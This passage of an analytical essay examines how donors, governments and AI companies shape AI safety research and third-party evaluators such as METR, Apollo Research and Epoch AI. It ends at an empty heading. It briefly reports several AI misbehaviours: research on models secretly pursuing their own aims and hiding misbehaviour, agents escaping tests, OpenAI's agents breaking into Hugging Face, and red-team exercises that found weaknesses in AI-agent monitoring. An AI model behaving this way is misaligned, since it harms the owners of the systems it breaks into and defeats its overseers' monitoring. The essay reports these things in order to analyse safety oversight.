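Donors could influence a field without choosing any topics if researchers were afraid to offend them. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns *Democratising Risk*, a December 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk. In it, they criticised the field's methods and the dominance of what they called the techno-utopian approach, which draws on transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism.

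In a statement published with the paper, they said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. Senior scholars had told them privately that nobody who criticised central figures in effective altruism would get money from its donors, such as Open Philanthropy. According to the statement, some of these people tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Others thanked the two authors for saying what they would not dare to say themselves.

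Cremer and Kemp complained that the fears about funding existed, and that a field in which a few rich donors can inspire such fears is not free. They wrote that they did not know whether the fears were warranted, and they did not accuse Open Philanthropy of threatening anyone.

Some reviewers rejected the criticism altogether, telling Cremer and Kemp that the community already welcomed dissent and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate. MacAskill replied publicly that the story pained him, and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism, longtermism and the practical conclusions people draw from them.

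Cremer and Kemp did publish the paper, so any attempt to suppress it failed. They did not name the people who privately warned them, so outsiders cannot verify those warnings. Outsiders could still test whether such warnings are accurate by comparing the later grants of researchers who have publicly criticised longtermism with those of similar researchers who have not. If the critics won just as much funding, the donors would have a good answer to the charge of retaliation. But the comparison would miss researchers who were too frightened to publish, the people Cremer and Kemp were most worried about.

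MacAskill's offer is evidence of goodwill, but it does not remove the source of the fear, because critics who accept it will depend on the same donors. The statement proposed structural remedies, including breaking up the large funders, protecting whistle-blowers and giving ordinary members a say in grants. Coefficient Giving has since reorganised its work into 13 funds that take money from several donors. This may make it less dependent on one fortune, but all 13 funds belong to one organisation.

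### The case for the donors

The donors paid for research that few others wanted to fund. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". When universities and governments ignore a subject, the first money for it almost inevitably comes from people who already believe in it, as it did for many causes that now look respectable.

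This defence is strongest for grants made before 2022 and does not automatically justify current ones. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Money given to a neglected field adds something that would otherwise be missing, but the same amount given to a crowded field may mainly affect which part of it grows.

Defenders can also say that the donors fund their own critics. Besides MacAskill's offer, they can cite Transformer's article, which describes AI safety as an "intellectual bubble" where people may mistake groupthink for truth. The article names Coefficient Giving as part of the problem and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. A donor who wanted only praise would be unlikely to fund such criticism. But the article accepts that advanced AI may be extremely dangerous and calls for better research on the danger. Donors can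 more easily tolerate this kind of criticism of their methods than pay for work that rejects their purpose.

Many of the field's results are public and open to challenge. The safety papers that Roytburg and Miller counted came from established conferences. Other researchers have criticised some of the field's most alarming findings. One group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, to research 50 years ago that claimed to teach apes language. They warned that a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected rogue AI might read too much into a model's behaviour.

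Researchers in the field have also published disappointing results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit, reported that a new kind of training had reduced hidden misbehaviour by AI models about thirtyfold but had not eliminated it. Google DeepMind has scaled back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Work on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which was central when MIRI led the field, has shrunk since researchers turned to language models. So the field does drop or revise ideas, including ones its early donors supported.

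But the field still relies heavily on forums whose members are expected to agree quickly on who is worth hearing. The AI Alignment Forum, one of its main venues, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Krueger has listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding ordinary conferences. One is that they already work with everyone they want to talk to. A better reason is that conferences are slow, since even the fastest take about three months.

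Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so testing cannot settle every question and donors get little feedback on whether their strategy works. Unlike donors who fund malaria nets, who can count deaths, those who fund research on the loss of control over AI have to judge it mostly by whether experts find it promising, and they have helped to train many of those experts.

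### Have governments overtaken the donors?

The donors would matter less if public agencies now paid for most AI safety research. According to the 2026 genealogy, government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". The genealogy lists 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, with a source for each, and adds up 79 grants worth $764 million. Philanthropies gave $415 million of that (54%), governments gave $339 million (44%), and companies gave $9 million through an industry fund. These totals cover the whole period, while the claim about government money concerns the balance from 2023 onwards.

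The claim depends heavily on how one counts British money. In 2023 the UK budgeted £100 million, about $125 million, for the body that became its AI Security Institute. With the NSF's $20 million, the government total for that year was $145 million, well above the combined total of about $88 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the £100 million was to be spent over time, and the institute's budget is about £50 million a year. If only half of the £100 million is counted for 2023, the government total drops to about $83 million, slightly less than the two donors gave.

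The comparison after 2023 is no more certain. If the UK's £100 million and the NSF programme are counted under 2023, governments' commitments from 2024 onwards come to about $194 million, including C$50 million from Canada over five years and A$29.9 million from Australia over four. Coefficient Giving's $205 million since January 2024 exceeds that total, but the genealogy includes only a small part of it.

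The genealogy's government total also includes some private money. Its figure for the UK can be reached only by counting the whole Alignment Project as government money, including the share from OpenAI and other outside backers. The $20 million for the NSF programme includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The compiler notes these overlaps in the data but does not subtract them from the government total.

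Other choices could overstate philanthropy's share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly totals may include grants unrelated to AI. Government institutes also spend much of their money on their own staff, who test models and advise ministers, while Coefficient Giving's $205 million covers outside groups of many kinds, so neither figure measures research alone. The genealogy also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest sum.

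Its account of spending on governance, meaning rules and institutions for AI, also needs care. It reports that this spending rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but the yearly figures it quotes omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to the centre at Georgetown. The compiler also warns that recent years contain more events partly because they were easier to research, and that any explanation of why topics rose or fell is only an interpretation.

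The genealogy shows that governments went from funding almost none of this work to funding a large part of it within about three years, but it is not reliable evidence that they fund most of it.

Government funding can also change what researchers study. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which has since done prominent work on whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Researchers who depend on a government may come to share its interests too. But those who can apply to both a government and a donor have less reason to fear displeasing either.

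### What the field would have studied without them

Nobody in this literature has estimated what AI safety would look like if longtermist donors had never funded it. Some of the research would probably exist anyway. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way of training AI systems from people's preferences. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a chatbot learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. The number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because companies use it to make their products follow instructions. Safety researchers may have sped up its development, but companies would have had strong reasons to invent something like it.

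Research on AI's present harms offers a rough comparison. Campos and Schiff describe how AI ethics grew out of older work on computing and engineering ethics and drew unusual government attention for such a new subject. It did not become part of the longtermist movement. So a field concerned with AI's effects could grow without longtermist donors, but it paid less attention to extinction. Without them, the research most likely to have stayed small is work with no obvious commercial use and no established academic discipline, such as MIRI's theory of agents.

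Donors seem to matter less to the field's growth than they once did. Researchers posted 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, by the genealogy's count, which includes each paper only once. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety fell between 2021 and 2024, whichever figure one uses for 2024. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more obvious cause of the surge in papers than philanthropy. But the donors had already paid to train some of the people who supervised the new researchers, and a paper can appear years after the grant that made it possible.

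The collapse of FTX could provide a better test. Some researchers suddenly lost funding because of fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange, not because of the quality of their work. One could compare what they studied over the next few years with the work of similar researchers whose donors stayed solvent. If those who lost grants moved to other subjects, the money had been keeping them in AI safety. If they carried on with help from universities or companies, the donor had mattered less than critics think. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT appeared in the same month and created jobs for almost everyone in the field. Other donors may also have rescued the most promising projects, so the comparison would have to include the people they turned down.

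## Whether safety evaluators are independent of the companies they assess

Donors also pay for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. Third-party evaluators test a company's models or review its safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether companies might lose control of their most advanced systems, and it refuses payment from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study of hidden misbehaviour described earlier, asks the companies it assesses for payment.

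### Two ways to pay for a review

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading ones. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its donors. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

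Under these rules, METR cannot lose a contract with an AI company over a harsh review or receive donations from the company's staff for a favourable one. But the company can still withhold access. METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Donors could pay for tokens if a company stopped providing them, but METR would still need the company's permission to test models before release.

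METR's donors may also prefer certain findings. People who fear a catastrophe are more likely than others to fund an organisation that looks for signs of one, and METR might find it harder to raise $71 million if it reported every year that it had found no cause for concern. That pressure would make METR too hard on the companies, whereas most of its critics accuse it of being too soft.

Apollo Research wants evaluation to work more like an established industry. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks for a fair market fee. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

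These rules stop a company from paying extra for a clean result or disguising a bonus as a research grant. They also prevent an employee who owns shares in OpenAI from judging OpenAI's models. But Apollo still has reason to want to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for a review and expects to do four more for the same company. A harsh report could cost it $2 million in future fees, even though its fee for that report is fixed. Accountants and credit-rating agencies face the same problem, but they usually have many more customers. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models cannot easily afford to lose one as a customer.

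Charging fees makes an evaluator less dependent on donors, who may lose interest or own shares in the companies being assessed. The company controls the evaluator's access whether or not it pays a fee.

### The benchmark OpenAI paid for

The influence of company funding is harder to judge when the funding is undisclosed. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by dozens of mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

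Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, so they could not decide whether they wanted to help it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

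No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and published a score of about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's own result from December. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result unflattering to its funder. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, may have used more computing power, and used a different set of problems.

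Epoch responded to the dispute by explaining who owned the problems and who could see them. It also withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, to check whether a model did as well on those as on the rest, and promised to tell future contributors earlier about funding and access. Apollo's rules on fees would not have prevented this dispute, because it was about the lack of disclosure to contributors, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's payment depended on a score.

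Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including at least $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025. Of that, $70,000 was for FrontierMath. A list of donations might not have revealed OpenAI's original deal with Epoch, though, because OpenAI had commissioned a product rather than made a donation.

### Former colleagues and shared offices

METR's rules on money do not cover friendships or past jobs. Infobae reports that METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. METR became independent in 2023, and its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario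 Amodei, once shared a house with Christiano and with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). SE Gyges praises METR's candour but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

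That standard makes sense for the people who write a particular review, but it would be hard to apply to the whole organisation, because many people who understand how AI companies train their models learned it by working for one. A former employee may also be harder on a company than a stranger would be. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI complaining that his team was becoming its advocacy arm, now works at METR. The solution is probably to keep the people with the closest ties off the review, which is how Apollo handles shares. METR says it tries to mitigate conflicts of interest and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

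But outsiders cannot see all of METR's relationships. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a few staff. METR applies them to information about its funding and its dealings with AI companies, as well as to unreleased models. It needs some secrecy to get access, since no company would show an unreleased model to an evaluator who might talk about it. It is harder to see why information about funding would need the same protection, except where a donor wants to remain anonymous.

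### Does Anthropic's stock fund METR?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators "such as METR" to their offices. On 14 September Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argues that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, that it is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll", and that Congress should investigate. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

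The allegation consists of several linked claims, and the evidence for them varies. The table also includes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic whom Bass's post does not mention.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and his foundation now holds the shares | Documented |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of the foundation's portfolio | Unsupported |
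| The same foundation is the main funder of Coefficient Giving | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving depends on Anthropic's success | Disputed |
| Coefficient Giving funds METR | Unsupported |
| Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic and funds METR | Documented, but the amounts are not public |
| Anthropic pays METR | Unsupported, and METR denies it |

Moskovitz wrote that "our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation", with no personal benefit to him. According to Protos, Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares into an unnamed non-profit in early 2025. Bass identifies it as Good Ventures Foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also reports the transfer, and both outlets cite a value of about $500 million.

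Bass's figure of $7.7 billion seems to come from Forbes's estimate that the shares were at most 0.8% of Anthropic. In May 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and 0.8% of that is $7.72 billion. The increase from $500 million is plausible, because investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). But Bass treats the result as a minimum, although Forbes gave 0.8% as a maximum.

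His claim that the stock is most of the foundation's portfolio is weaker. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and groups private investments together without naming Anthropic. If the foundation held $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares on top of that, they would make up about 43% of the total. The proportion would be higher if the $10.1 billion already included the shares at an older price, but the filing does not establish that they are the majority.

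Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. That is correct but matters little, since Good Ventures supplies most of what Coefficient gives away. His answer about the source of the money is stronger. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Anthropic shares could pay for much of Coefficient's future work, but if they became worthless, the foundation would still have billions of dollars in other assets.

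The weakest part of Bass's argument is the connection between Coefficient and METR. METR's public list of supporters includes TED's Audacious Project funding initiative, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and large foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences. It includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The list is incomplete, and money from either could have reached METR through an intermediary, but Bass would have to show that it did. Large gifts to METR from Coefficient's board members would be a direct conflict of interest, as a commenter quoted by Protos wrote, but Protos reports no evidence of such gifts.

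Tallinn is an Anthropic investor with a more direct financial link to METR. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and he is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. Nobody has published the size of his original stake, and he told Äripäev that several later rounds had diluted it considerably. Without knowing how much he gave or how much METR received from others, nobody can say whether METR depends on him.

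Bass's argument would fit Redwood Research better than METR, because Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the break-in. If Redwood's funding gave it an interest in Anthropic's success, it would have had a reason to treat OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, too harshly, so a donor's shares in one company can also bias reviews of its competitors.

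Moskovitz's promise not to profit answers a charge of greed, but Bass's charge is slightly different. A donor who gives shares to a foundation no longer benefits when their price rises, but people who hope for grants from the foundation do, which gives them a conflict of interest. Whether this conflict affects METR depends on the missing link. The claims that METR could not survive without Anthropic, or is on its payroll, go well beyond the evidence.

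### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

The problem Bass describes could become more serious when Anthropic's employees start giving their money away. All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts the pledges at about $38 billion in total, if each founder owns 1.8% of the company, at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times what Coefficient has directed since 2014. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. At that valuation, the same stakes would make the pledges worth about $200 billion, although new shares will probably have reduced each founder's percentage.

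Other employees will have money to give too. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that would come to $37 billion a year. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of what those companies are worth, so a crash would cut the budget for oversight just when it was most needed. Groups that depend on new gifts do face this danger, but a foundation that sold its shares before a crash could keep making grants through it.

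The money matters for evaluators because many likely donors know them. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that companies have independent organisations review their safety claims and requires those organisations to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, wrote that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. (He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders who made the pledge.) If many reviewers accepted such donations, Anthropic might struggle to find one that met its requirement. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another post on the EA Forum, asks what will happen if a company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups meant to oversee it.

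METR's ban on gifts from employees of leading AI companies is a good defence when an employee gives directly, but it is harder to apply when she gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to fund METR. This could easily happen, because METR already receives money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. METR could ask pooled funds to keep such money separate, or it could refuse grants from any fund that takes it.

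A strict evaluator would also be at a disadvantage. If METR turned down the money and a less careful evaluator accepted it, the less careful one could hire more staff and review more models. This is Holman and Bruner's industrial selection again, and one evaluator cannot prevent it with good rules of its own, because the rules would have to cover every evaluator.

Evaluators may also anticipate future gifts. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection programme at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, wrote in December 2025 about the coming increase in donations from Anthropic's staff. He concluded that charities he cared about would have more money the following year and planned his own giving accordingly. SecureBio now reviews part of Anthropic's risk report. A ban on accepting gifts cannot prevent such expectations, though nothing suggests that Kaufman's have affected SecureBio's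 reviews.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could have had other reasons for turning the group down. But employees who made their fortunes at Anthropic will probably give less to people who want to stop its work than to people who want to make it safer. If so, the effect should show in which groups grow, whether or not it shows in the reviews.

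### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published some harsh criticism of Anthropic, which we would not expect if Anthropic controlled it. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating such work. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

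Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used its models. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

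METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in the most important fields. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the first. A company therefore could not make the criticism look mistaken by correcting its report afterwards.

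METR has been milder at other times. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly. That month, a METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and Redwood ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October and again found weaknesses.

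How much the May review counts against capture depends on how often a captured evaluator would publish something like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would find faults this serious in 60% of such reviews and that a captured one would publish them in 20%. Someone who began with a 50% suspicion that METR was captured should then reduce it to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

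That is a large change, but it does not rule out capture. Even a captured evaluator might publish some criticism, because few people would trust one that never found fault. The review also did Anthropic little harm, since METR criticised the argument but accepted the conclusion, and Anthropic did not have to delay or withdraw a model. It would be stronger evidence of independence if METR contradicted Anthropic's judgement that a model was safe to release, especially just before the company sold shares to the public.

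Capture could also affect what METR chooses to examine. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that it had not made public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. That question may have been outside the review's scope, but readers who see only the published criticism cannot tell which questions METR avoided.

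A fairer test would have several evaluators review the same report, some with ties to Anthropic or its investors and some without. If the evaluators with ties consistently found fewer or less serious faults, that would be evidence of bias. Comparing METR's reviews of Anthropic with its reviews of OpenAI would be easier but harder to interpret, since one company's reports might be better than the other's.

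### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's plan gives evaluators more access and makes their independence more important. Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so they could report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not its rivals did, and signed an eight-week agreement with METR.

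In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them without revealing what was removed.

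Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. At the lowest level, where SecureBio has begun, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

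These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier informal trials. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing it access. But the company can decline to renew the agreement, which lasts only eight weeks. The six employees will also work alongside the people they assess, which could strengthen the social ties METR already discloses.

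Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. The staffing complaint seems justified if other companies adopt the same arrangement. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and a team of six at each of five companies would require 30 people. The complaint about authority is more serious, because a bank cannot choose its supervisors or dismiss them when it dislikes their findings, whereas AI companies currently choose who reviews them.

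It is also unclear who will pay once embedded evaluation becomes routine. METR's rules imply that its donors, rather than Anthropic, pay the six people at the company. Donors might fund that for a short trial, but permanent teams at every large AI company would cost far more, and much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from those companies' founders and staff. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture and presumably expects a fee.

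Safety evaluations could also be funded the way the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds its supervision of national banks, with fees that the banks must pay whether or not they like its findings. AI companies could pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. The companies would bear the cost, as Apollo wants, without being able to reward or dismiss a particular evaluator. But the public body would need legal power to secure access, and the industry or politicians could put pressure on it.

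## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve as marketing or lobbying

Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI companies was part of a wider call in September 2026 to slow development of the most advanced AI. Three months earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and many people suspected a connection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that President Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a "distraction". Huang has an interest in the question too, because AI companies that slow down will buy fewer chips. Chinese state media described Anthropic's announcement as a response to Chinese competition.

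### Two commercial explanations

The advertising hypothesis is that companies talk about catastrophe to persuade customers and investors that their products are powerful. The lobbying hypothesis is that they do it to frighten legislators into passing laws that cost their rivals more than themselves. (Critics also say that the warnings distract people from AI's present harms, which is a separate question.) The table compares what we would expect under each hypothesis with what we would expect if the companies were simply worried.

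| | Advertising | Lobbying | Worry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Companies with something to sell, more than outsiders | Market leaders, more than small rivals | Well-informed people inside and outside companies |
| When | Around product launches and fundraising | When rivals catch up or legislators draft bills | When models improve or something goes wrong |
| To whom | Customers, investors and the press | Legislators and officials | Anyone who could reduce the danger |
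| Which laws companies support | None in particular | Laws that small or foreign rivals would find hardest to obey | Laws that also restrict the company itself |

The timing of a warning is poor evidence of whether it serves as marketing or lobbying, because in 2026 models improved, agents escaped from tests, companies raised money and legislators drafted bills, all within a few months. Cases in which a company lost something by issuing a warning are more informative.

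### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, and withheld the full version in case people used it to mass-produce spam or fake news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a copy.

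OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2 made the model far more famous than most research models. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that March, and Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion. This timing is consistent with the warning having served as advertising, but an impressive model would have helped OpenAI raise money with or without a warning, and the company had no product on sale.

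The private arguments among OpenAI's staff are better evidence of whether they believed the warning about GPT-2. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's research at the time, constantly insisted the company's work was too dangerous to release. Customers could not hear those arguments. The warning was probably a false alarm that at least some of the model's developers believed, though it also showed the industry how much attention a warning could attract.

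### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had much more to lose when it held back Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but until June offered them only to selected partners, who used them to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead over its rivals because of the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in his newsletter, thezvi.

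A rough calculation shows how much the delay could have cost Anthropic. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a general release in February would have raised revenue by 10%, an invented figure, the four-month delay cost about $1.1 billion. But investors were considering a valuation of about $2 trillion, and a reputation for building frighteningly capable models would be worth $20 billion if it raised that by 1%. The lost revenue therefore does not rule out a commercial motive, although nobody has shown that the delay raised the valuation.

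Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's cautious decisions were costly, and he does not think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced the company to make several of those decisions.

Mythos also caused what Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* calls a panic about hacking by AI agents, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft showed off their own cybersecurity tools. The alarm was good publicity for all such tools, but it was also justified, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

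### Calls to slow down before a share sale

In July 2026 more than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, warned that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Information Age describes the letter as begging the US government to slow AI down, but the passage it quotes says only that the world may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the technical and political means to slow the whole industry deliberately. On 12 September Amodei published his own call for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it.

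Anthropic was meanwhile preparing one of the largest share sales in history. It could raise up to $100 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But the sale cannot explain why employees of Google and Meta, which went public long ago, signed the July letter. Amodei also had other reasons to speak when he did, since his call came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and four days after a widely read resignation from Anthropic.

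The calls to slow down are more suspicious for being conditional than for their timing. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much stopping depends on coordination, since any of them could stop alone (reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. That may be right, but a company with no intention of stopping would say the same.

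In October Anthropic published its prospectus for potential investors. Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that 93 of its 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The prospectus is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because investors can sue over risks that a company left out, which gives its lawyers good reason to include even remote ones.

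Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm Anthropic's business. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that warnings of catastrophe are advertising. Executives who thought fear was good for sales would have little reason to list it as a business risk, though their lawyers might have insisted on the disclosure.

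Anthropic makes its sales pitch in another part of the document, where it presents itself as unusually well placed to deal with the dangers of AI and says of safe and trustworthy systems that "the market will reward it". On this version of the marketing hypothesis, the company is advertising its care more than its power, and the more dangerous AI seems, the more that care is worth. This version explains better than the original why Anthropic warns more than its rivals do. It also makes the company's spending on safety relevant. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, but 6% is a small share for a company that lists human extinction among its business risks.

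### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

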